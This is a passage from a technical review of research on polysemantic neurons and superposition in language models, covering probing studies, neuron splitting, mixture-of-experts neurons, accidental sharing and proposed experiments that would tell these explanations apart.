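Suppose a model with 10,000 neurons represents 50,000 features and gives 2,000 of them their own neurons. A model with 40,000 neurons might represent 400,000 features and give 8,000 of them their own. The number of dedicated neurons would quadruple, but the share of features that have one would fall from 4% to 2%. Probing tests the same fixed list of features in each model, so it can detect changes in how models represent those features, but not changes in the share of all features that have their own neurons.

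### From 256 neurons to one

To measure the effect of model size, Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to reduce their probes from 256 neurons to one in each of the seven Pythia models. They then took the F1 score from the best layer and averaged it over the features in each collection. The less a score falls as the number of neurons in the probe shrinks, the fewer neurons the feature needs.

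On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but this trend varied across collections of features. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated in a few neurons as models grew. Features for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, which surprised the researchers. For some of the simplest plain-text features, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

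Some of the average improvement could arise because larger models have more neurons to search, which makes it easier to find one that happens to track the feature. Gurnee and colleagues compared their scores with those of random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer, but they used only k mixtures for each probe. A stricter control would compare the best neuron with the best of as many random mixtures as there were neurons to choose from. The steady scores for parts of speech and compound words suggest that a larger search does not raise every score, unless these scores were already near the maximum.

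### Learning features in order of usefulness

Gurnee and colleagues propose two explanations for the differences between features. The first comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), who suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that models learn separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, in order of how much each reduces the average loss. Larger models learn more of these quanta. Parts of speech and common compounds would come early, so even the smallest Pythia model learns them. Facts about people and some context features would come later and get single neurons only in larger models.

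Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency with which text calls on the kth skill follows a power law:

pₖ ∝ k^−(α + 1)

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount when a model uses it, a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining avoidable loss proportional to n^−α. The total loss can then fall smoothly as models get larger, even though they learn each skill abruptly.

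They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a small network had to decide whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the hidden layer grew from 10 to 500 neurons, networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. All subtasks were equally important per occurrence, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of average importance.

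The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, as it would if the prediction depended on a single skill, but for most tokens it improved at several sizes. Each of these predictions may depend on several skills, or the models may learn some things gradually. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training, and it proposes other models of learning to address such problems.

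The order in which models learn features also doesn't determine how many neurons each feature gets. If a small model lacks a fact entirely, a probe should do badly even with 256 neurons. If the model represents the fact with many neurons, the probe should do well with 256 and badly with one. Only the second case would show a feature moving from many neurons to a few as the model grows.

Under this theory, sharing could even increase with size. Michaud and colleagues consider the case where every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of skills grows in proportion to the parameters. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the parameters outside the embeddings increase about 340 times, from 19 million to 6.4 billion, while the neurons increase only 43 times. The number of skills per neuron would then rise about eightfold. This is only a rough illustration, because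 a skill is not the same as a feature, but it is compatible with the probing results. The features researchers probe for could gain their own neurons while a growing number of rarer features share the rest.

### Splitting one neuron into several

The second mechanism is neuron splitting, in which a larger model replaces one neuron for a broad feature with several for narrower features. For example, a single neuron for text in capitals could split into separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting.

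Splitting lowers the score at k = 1 even though the neurons have become more specific. Suppose half of the tokens in capitals are abbreviations, 30% are constants and 20% are shouting. In the small model, one neuron detects them all and has an F1 of 1. In the larger model, each of the three kinds has its own neuron, and the best single neuron detects only abbreviations. Its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. With two neurons the score rises to 0.89, and with three it returns to 1.

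Together, the two mechanisms can explain almost any result. If a feature's score at k = 1 rises with model size, the feature has gained its own neuron. If the score falls, the neuron has split. If it stays the same, either the small model had already learned the feature or the two effects have cancelled out. Gurnee and colleagues also report that some features get neurons "somewhat randomly" as models grow, which neither mechanism predicts. The random starting weights could be responsible, since each model size was trained only once. Michaud and colleagues likewise suspect that starting weights influenced which subtasks their small networks learned.

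Each mechanism makes predictions that could fail if researchers measured more than the k = 1 score:

- If splitting lowers the score, the best neuron should keep its precision and lose recall, and probes for the narrower features should find neurons for them. A loss of precision would instead suggest that the neuron has started to respond to other things.
- If learning order raises the score, the features that reduce the average loss most should get neurons in smaller models than the others do. Researchers would have to measure these reductions before looking at the probes.

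Gurnee and colleagues suggest testing for splitting directly by predicting the broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower neurons' activations, but they did not run this test.

### Describing neurons automatically

Early attempts to use one language model to describe another's neurons seemed to show that larger models are harder to interpret. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the five that activated each neuron most strongly, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). They then had a model predict each neuron's activations from its description and scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual activations.

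In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reported that the technique worked poorly for larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Most of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored poorly, and just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A low score may mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that people have no word for its feature, or that GPT-4 failed to recognize the pattern. Human descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's. The poor results for larger models therefore don't show that those models have fewer dedicated neurons.

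Better methods have since produced much higher scores for a larger model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. They generated 25 descriptions for each neuron and kept the best. On a sample of 100 neurons, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The average for Bills and colleagues was 0.151, but the two studies used different models, texts and scoring methods, so we cannot attribute the improvement to the larger model.

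The new scores also provide little evidence about weak activations, because Choi and colleagues tested each description on the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly and on only five random ones. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. The descriptions of these neurons could seem more accurate than they are, as with the GPT-2 XL neurons that Huang and colleagues tested.

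### Neurons with two signs

Llama uses a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies the results. If z is its input from the residual stream, its activation is

a = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. The first factor acts as a gate because the activation is close to zero when w₁ · z is strongly negative. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign. For example, if w₁ · z is 4, the gate is about 3.9, so the activation is about 3.9 if w₂ · z is 1 and about −3.9 if it is −1.

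One neuron can therefore respond strongly to two things and send opposite signals to later layers for each. Choi and colleagues found a neuron that activated most positively on texts mentioning places such as the "eastern Sierra" and the east coast, and most negatively on texts about the Pacific Northwest. They described every neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits each of a neuron's two weight vectors into 25 components, describes each component, and then combines the descriptions into one for each sign.

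In these models, "a feature has its own neuron" could mean that the feature has the whole neuron or only its positive or negative values. The east-west neuron is a mild case because its two features are related. If they were unrelated, the neuron would be polysemantic even if each sign corresponded to only one feature. A one-neuron probe could still detect either feature, because a single threshold can separate large positive values, or large negative ones, from everything else.

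The formula also has no bias, so researchers cannot calculate b‖w‖ for the neurons of such a model. Gurnee and colleagues used b‖w‖ as evidence of superposition in early layers. Testing that claim in Llama requires a different measure.

### Neurons inside experts

"Neuron" also means something different in mixture-of-experts models. Each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A neuron inside an expert has no effect on tokens that the router sends only to other experts.

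*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested whether neurons are more specific in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary (dense) models. It probed 12 models for 58 features, including parts of speech, LaTeX and programming languages, using one to 64 neurons at a time. Probes of neurons inside experts often reached nearly the highest score with just one neuron, while probes of dense models did much worse with one neuron and improved as more were added.

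The advantage was larger for models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of them, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Total parameter count does not explain the advantage, because OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B even though both have about 7 billion parameters. OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of its parameters per token. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) had already found that toy networks with experts were more monosemantic than dense ones and did not show the abrupt changes seen in dense toy models. It left open whether this would hold for large transformers.

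The comparison probably overstates the advantage, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. Suppose the router sends a quarter of all verbs to one expert, where a neuron detects them perfectly. The neuron's F1 is 1 on those tokens, but over the whole text its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4. The router has split the feature among several experts, much as a larger dense model might split it among neurons.

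The filter can also make the test easier. Herbst and colleagues started with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but an expert may receive mostly one kind. If 90% of its tokens are positive, a probe that always predicts "present" has an F1 of 0.95. Taking the best expert as well as the best layer gives mixture-of-experts models a further advantage. A fairer comparison would test every neuron on all tokens, with an activation of zero where the router did not choose the neuron's expert.

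### Would the results hold for GPT-4?

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic insights to transfer to GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. They had found similar patterns in seven models that spanned about a hundredfold range in size, but all seven belonged to one family and were trained on the same text. The researchers acknowledged that the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models, and that larger models might depend on something their analysis had missed.

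OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so outside researchers cannot test this expectation directly. Later studies of other models have tested parts of it.

| Finding | Original evidence | Evidence from larger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of shared neurons identify compound words | Pythia-1B | Llama 2 also joins tokens in early layers, but those experiments tested whole layers |
| Single neurons detect contexts such as French | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B have language neurons, mostly studied in groups |
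| Common words have their own neurons | GPT2-small and GPT2-medium | OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters |
| Some features gain neurons with size while others split | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters | no direct repetition |

The best-supported results in a large model are those for common words. The main example of superposition, in which three shared neurons identify "social security", comes from a 1-billion-parameter model, and the later work on larger models did not look for such combinations.

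*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that size alone did not make image models easier to interpret. For language models, researchers could repeat the sweep from 256 neurons to one on a recent family of dense models with several sizes and training runs, using features of known frequency and importance. They could then tell whether a feature's score changed because of the model's size, the model's starting weights or the feature splitting into narrower ones.

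## Could something other than superposition explain the mixed neurons?

Superposition is only one possible reason why neurons respond to unrelated things. Training may mix features by accident, features may lie at an angle to the neuron axes, or the things that activate a neuron may be more related than they seem. Any of these can produce polysemantic neurons, even in a layer that has enough neurons for its features.

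Whether there are enough neurons depends on two averages: t, the number of features that each neuron takes part in, and u, the number of neurons that each feature uses. If a layer has N neurons and F features, then N × t and F × u both equal the number of neuron-feature pairs, so

F/N = t/u

Superposition among neurons therefore requires t to be larger than u. In the mixed two-neuron code for French and legal text, t and u are both 2, so there are as many features as neurons. In the crowded code, t is 2 but u is only 4/3, because French and legal text use one neuron each and Go code uses two. The ratio of t to u is then 1.5, which corresponds to three features in two neurons.

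A list of a neuron's unrelated triggers shows how many phrases the neuron responds to, but not how many neurons respond to each phrase. Suppose each of the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia-1B responds to 20 unrelated phrases. If five neurons respond to each phrase, the layer represents 32,768 phrases. If 50 do, it represents only about 3,300, few enough for each phrase to have had its own neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for compound words, one to five neurons usually stood out, but the top 50 all scored high, so either five or 50 neurons per phrase is possible.

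### Sharing by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that features can end up sharing a neuron even when there are plenty of neurons. They call this incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a small network that passes n features through m neurons and then restores them:

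x′ = ReLU(WWᵀx)

Row Wᵢ of the matrix W contains the weights that connect feature i to each neuron. There are at least as many neurons as features, and the neurons have no activation function of their own. Each training example contains exactly one feature, at full strength. The loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

where j runs over all features other than i. The first term favours rows of length 1, which restore their features at full strength. The second penalizes interference, and the third is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

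The first and third terms together concentrate each feature in one neuron. Apart from a constant factor, the first term makes a weight w grow at the rate (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w, so larger weights grow faster, while the third shrinks every weight at the same rate λ. If ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, weights above 0.1 grow and weights below 0.1 shrink. As the row approaches length 1, this threshold rises until only one weight is left. A feature therefore usually ends up in the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight for it.

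Two features have the same starting neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, Wᵢ · Wⱼ is negative and ReLU turns it into zero, so sharing costs nothing and training does not undo it. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, half of them with opposite signs, the expected number of shared neurons is about

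n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons out of 256, 16 out of 1,024 and 4 out of 4,096. The experiments covered this range, and their results matched the formula fairly well. The expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when the network has more than 16,384 neurons.

If neurons were shared because there are too few of them, sharing should mostly stop once there is a neuron for every feature, whereas accidental sharing continues and declines only gradually. Accidental sharing also leaves neurons unused. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, at least 768 neurons represent nothing while about 16 represent two features each. The dead neurons in OPT are easier to reconcile with accidental sharing than with a shortage.

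One reader of the preliminary report objected that the result depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes did. The researchers agreed that they should test this, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The assumption holds exactly for n-grams of the same length, so accidental sharing is most plausible for the same features that provide the best evidence of superposition.

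But the compound-word neurons in Pythia don't fit this toy network well. The toy network gives each feature one neuron, while "social security" stands out in Pythia only when several neurons are added together. The toy network also lets two features share a neuron by using positive activations for one and negative activations for the other. This is impossible in Pythia because the output of a GELU neuron never falls below about −0.17. (It would be possible in Llama, whose gated neurons can have large positive or negative outputs.) The preliminary report suggests that context could also tell two features apart, which would work in Pythia.

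The number of polysemantic neurons is also hard to explain by accidental sharing. If a layer had as many features as neurons, the formula would make a quarter of its neurons polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues examined neuron 0 of layer 1 in seven models, and all seven neurons responded to unrelated n-grams. If each had a one in four chance of being shared, the chance of all seven being shared would be about 1 in 16,000. Each neuron also responded to many n-grams, which accidental sharing could produce only if the features outnumbered the neurons or each used many neurons.

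Lecomte and colleagues also found incidental polysemanticity in networks with noisy neurons, so it does not require the penalty on activations, which language models rarely use. Other training choices can also affect mixing. According to *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), starting a small network with negative biases made a large fraction of its neurons monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when it had fewer neurons than features. This did not happen without the negative starting biases. A trained network may therefore mix features more than their number requires.

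### Structure that exists before training

Probes might also detect phrases in neurons that weren't trained to represent them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) about MLP layers with suitable random weights. A weighted sum of the neurons in such a layer can approximate the AND of any two input features, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

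Suppose, for example, that three neurons with no bias happen to have the following weights for the words "social" and "security".

| Weights for "social" and "security" | "social" alone | "security" alone | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

None of the three neurons detects the phrase. But if we subtract the activations of the second and third from that of the first, the result is 0 for either word alone and 2 for both. Other words in the input add noise, which averages out over more neurons.

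Random neurons could even score well with a small k, because researchers pick the best neurons out of thousands, and a few will have large weights for both "social" and "security". These neurons would respond more to "social security" than to most other text, but they would also respond to any unrelated phrases that happened to have large weights.

The comparison with random mixtures of neurons doesn't rule this out, because the mixtures came from a trained layer. The strongly negative biases in Pythia's early layers do point to training, since networks usually start with biases near zero. But without ablations of the compound-word neurons, we can't be certain that the model uses them to recognize compounds.

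### One word with several senses

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that some neurons may seem polysemantic only because the inputs that activate them contain the same word in different senses. Their lexical contribution ratio is higher the more a shared word outweighs a shared meaning. It averaged 0.45 across the layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

They also tested individual neurons. For each word with two senses, they calculated how strongly a neuron distinguishes them:

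selectivity = |average on sense A − average on sense B| / standard deviation

If a neuron's average activation is 1.2 for financial banks and 1.0 for river banks, with a standard deviation of 0.8, its selectivity is 0.25. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-blind if this value is below 0.5 and sense-selective if it is above 2. Separately, they looked for neurons that respond reliably to one word and little to others, without using information about senses. In GPT-2, 67% of these word detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

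They then applied a standard polysemanticity score to the same data. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the neurons it flagged, both inputs contained the same word. Every example was built around an ambiguous word, so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary text.

Sense-blind neurons can together carry information about a word's meaning. In a test on 20 ambiguous words, a classifier using only sense-blind neurons in GPT-2 identified the correct sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the most selective neurons. Combining many neurons can make a distinction clear even if it is weak in each one, so a word's sense may be a feature with a large u.

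Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the effect is not simply inherited from the token embeddings. They calculated the ratio for the embeddings as a control, reasoning that a higher ratio in the MLP layers would show that these layers add to the effect. But the ratio was between 0.71 and 0.88 for the embeddings, and it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across GPT-2's layers. A simpler reading is that the embedding supplies the word's identity and later layers gradually add its meaning.

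The phrases that activate each compound-word neuron in Pythia mostly have no words in common, so shared words can't explain why one neuron responds to all of them. Shared words could explain a neuron that responds to "social security", "social media" and "social factors".

### Features at an angle to the neurons

In *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Chan argues that researchers often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, even though polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation for it. A change of axes can give every feature its own axis if there are no more features than neurons, but not if there are more.

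The activation function gives training a reason to align features with neurons, but Chan offers three reasons why this might fail without any shortage.

Neurons may be mixed because training stopped at a solution that is good but not the best. This is more likely when features are rare. If sharing a neuron causes errors only when both features are present, separating two rare features has a tiny benefit, which random noise in the weight updates or penalties on the weights can outweigh. Chan considers this one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. Rare features would tend to stay mixed even if the model had neurons to spare, so finding them in shared neurons is weak evidence of a shortage of neurons.

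Correlated features could also explain mixed neurons. If two properties of the text usually occur together, the model may represent a weighted combination of them in one neuron. Training data contains many correlations that people do not notice, so some triggers that seem unrelated may be related. Chan doubts that this explains the clearest cases in language models, and it seems especially unlikely for "prime factors" and "Schönheit".

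A computation can also require mixing. Chan trained a network with four ReLU neurons to multiply two independent numbers, x and y. The natural way to do this uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Neurons can approximate each square with straight segments. One of them might compute ReLU(x + y), which is large when x is large, when y is large or when both are. It would look polysemantic to a researcher who varied one input at a time. But the network has four neurons for only two inputs, so it has no shortage of neurons. We could equally say that x + y and x − y are the real features and that each neuron is monosemantic, so the diagnosis depends heavily on the choice of features.

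In the experiment with random mixtures of Pythia's neurons, single neurons predicted compounds better than the mixtures did. This is evidence against features at arbitrary angles to the neurons, but it does not rule out smaller deviations. In the mixed code, for example, each neuron responds twice as strongly to one feature as to the other, so it would still detect that feature better than most mixtures would.

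Even measuring the angle between features would not show whether there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues define superposition as features having overlapping directions that a decoder can still recover, so the mixed code counts, because the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) are not at right angles. They therefore add a measure called the packing degree, which is the number of overlapping features that a decoder can recover per dimension. It is 1 for the mixed code, and only a value above 1 means that there are more features than dimensions.

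Chan also questions whether features are always directions. In one image network, scaling up a layer's activations without changing their direction changed the predicted label from "cougar" to "fire screen". If the size of an activation pattern can change its meaning, counting directions does not give the number of features. In principle, a network could even store arbitrary facts in a dense binary code with no recognizable features, though Chan thinks training is unlikely to produce the codes of this kind that theorists have constructed.

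Chan concedes that no one has demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

### Does training produce superposition among neurons?

Each rival explanation becomes more plausible if training rarely produces computational superposition, in which a network computes more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about this. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x) separately for 100 features. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. They took this as evidence that it computed more than 50.

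Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The network also had a connection that bypassed the neurons, and this changed the task. In effect, the neurons had to produce

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that mixes the features slightly. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network lost its advantage, even if they started from a network that had already learned the original task. They ran each experiment only once, however, and did not fully explain how the network exploited the mixing.

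Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the bypass and varied the loss. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the other half, so it used no superposition. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, the network spread its errors over all 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons (u) and each neuron took part in 10 to 12 features (t), so t/u was close to 2, as it must be for 100 features in 50 neurons.

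They also tested whether the groups of neurons really represented the features. They moved the activation pattern of one feature onto the neurons of another, and in every pair they tested, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature.

These results show that computational superposition can arise in training but depends on the loss. Elhage and colleagues, however, found shared neurons in their absolute-value networks with squared error. One reason may be that the final ReLU in those networks removed much of the interference. Language models minimize a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct token, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Like the fourth power of the error, this loss penalizes large errors heavily, so training might favor models that handle many features imperfectly, but no experiment in the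 dispute used it.

### Methods that start without chosen features

Probing requires a list of features chosen in advance, and the results may depend on that list. With other methods, researchers look for patterns in the activations first and name them afterwards.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made an early attempt to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders and observed feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one direction with several narrower ones. The number of learned directions depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, so a large number doesn't prove that the model has that many features. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well on several tests as fully trained ones.

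Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, work directly with groups of neurons. They record the activations of all neurons in an MLP layer over many tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, expressed as weights on the neurons. Each column of Y lists how much every feature contributes to one token, and these contributions cannot be negative. To keep the groups of neurons small, the method keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z, up to a fixed percentage, and sets the rest to zero.

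To check the features, a language model described each one and wrote five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues compared the feature with the activations on both sets:

score = log(average similarity on matching sentences / average similarity on neutral sentences)

More than 75% of the features in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 had a positive score. This is an easy test to pass, since a score above zero only means the feature was more similar to the matching sentences. Amplifying the features while the model wrote text gave a stronger result. They steered the text towards the described concept more effectively than autoencoder features or directions calculated from labelled examples did.

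The method cannot determine how many neurons a feature uses, because the researchers set the percentage of weights to keep. It also cannot show whether a layer has too few neurons for its features, because it extracted only 100 to 400 features per layer, while a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. But it shows that groups of neurons can represent features better than the usual alternatives, and that the groups overlap. For example, the features for different weekdays share a core set of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. When Shafran and colleagues applied the method again to the features it had found, narrow ones such as JavaScript and Python combined into broader ones such as programming.

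This kind of overlap looks more like composition than superposition. A neuron that responds to all seven days of the week has a t of 7 if we count each day as a feature, but a t of 1 if it represents days of the week in general.

The scores were also relatively high in the first layer of Llama and GPT-2. Shafran and colleagues suggest that fewer concepts are entangled there because the activations have passed through fewer attention layers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that early layers use the most superposition. However, a method that extracts a few hundred features will mostly miss rare n-grams, which are the most likely to share neurons.

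### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers had generally traced circuits through autoencoder features because they assumed a circuit made of neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars", it should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

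They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference and kept the neurons with the highest contributions as the circuit. They then ran two tests. In the first, they fixed all neurons outside the circuit at their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained. In the second, they fixed only the neurons in the circuit. If the circuit were perfect, the whole preference would remain in the first test and none in the second.

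Their circuit of about 200 neurons, roughly 0.04% of the model's total, came close to passing both tests. The second test matters because it shows that the remaining neurons contained no backup that could take over. With the best method for estimating contributions, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

Arora and colleagues also built circuits from MLP outputs, the vectors that each MLP layer adds to the residual stream. When they estimated contributions with an older method, these circuits had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons. Unlike the neurons, the coordinates of these vectors are not a privileged basis. If features also lay at arbitrary angles to the neurons, the neurons should not have had this advantage. This is independent evidence against the rotated-feature explanation, although it comes from a grammatical task and may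 not apply to n-grams.

Verb agreement involves more than one feature, so the 200 neurons are not an estimate of u. The model has to identify the subject, detect whether it is plural and ignore any nouns between the subject and the verb. If the circuit contained ten features that shared no neurons, each would use 20 neurons on average. There could also be fewer than 200 different neurons, since Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence.

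A second task comes closer to single features. To name the capital of the state that contains a given city, the model first has to work out the state. Arora and colleagues again found small groups of neurons, rather than single neurons, that represented such intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. But these experiments did not test what else activates those neurons, so they provide information about u and almost none about t.

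### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would train small language models on artificial text, where researchers can set the number of features. Exactly 1,000 bigrams could help predict the next token, and the layer that detects them could have 500, 2,000 or 8,000 neurons. If features share neurons because there are too few neurons, sharing should be common with 500 neurons and rare with 2,000. If sharing happens by chance, the formula n²/(4m), with n features and m neurons, predicts about 125 shared neurons out of 2,000 and about 31 out of 8,000. The exact numbers could differ in a transformer, but the number of shared neurons should still fall gradually as the layer gets larger.

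Other experiments could use existing models.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if it is correct | Result if superposition is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure from random weights | Run the same probes on an untrained copy, and ablate the best neurons in the trained model | The untrained copy scores about as well, and ablation has little effect | The trained model scores higher, and ablating a group raises the loss after its phrase |
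| Shared word form | Group each neuron's triggers by the words they contain | One group per neuron | Several unrelated groups |
| Correlated features | Continue training on text in which the features no longer occur together | The neuron separates them | The features keep sharing, since exclusive features interfere less |
| Features at an angle | Estimate t and u from the same large sample of features | t is no larger than u | t is larger than u |

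The last experiment is the hardest because it needs a representative sample of the layer's features. Bigrams in layer 1 of Pythia would be a good starting point, since researchers can list them by frequency instead of choosing them by hand. For each bigram, they could ablate neurons one at a time and in groups to estimate how many the model uses.

The preliminary report on incidental polysemanticity proposes testing for accidental sharing in an existing model by duplicating a mixed neuron. Researchers would halve the output weights of both copies to keep the model's predictions the same, add a little noise to the input weights and continue training. If the sharing was accidental, each copy might end up representing one feature. In the toy network, this should happen about half the time, because the noise would push each feature independently towards one copy or the other.

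Duplicating a neuron also gives the model an extra neuron, which would help if the model had too few. To control for this, researchers could add a neuron with random weights to a second copy of the model and train that copy for just as long. If the model has too few neurons, the new one should lower the loss by taking on features that the model had represented badly or not at all. It should make little difference if the sharing was accidental.
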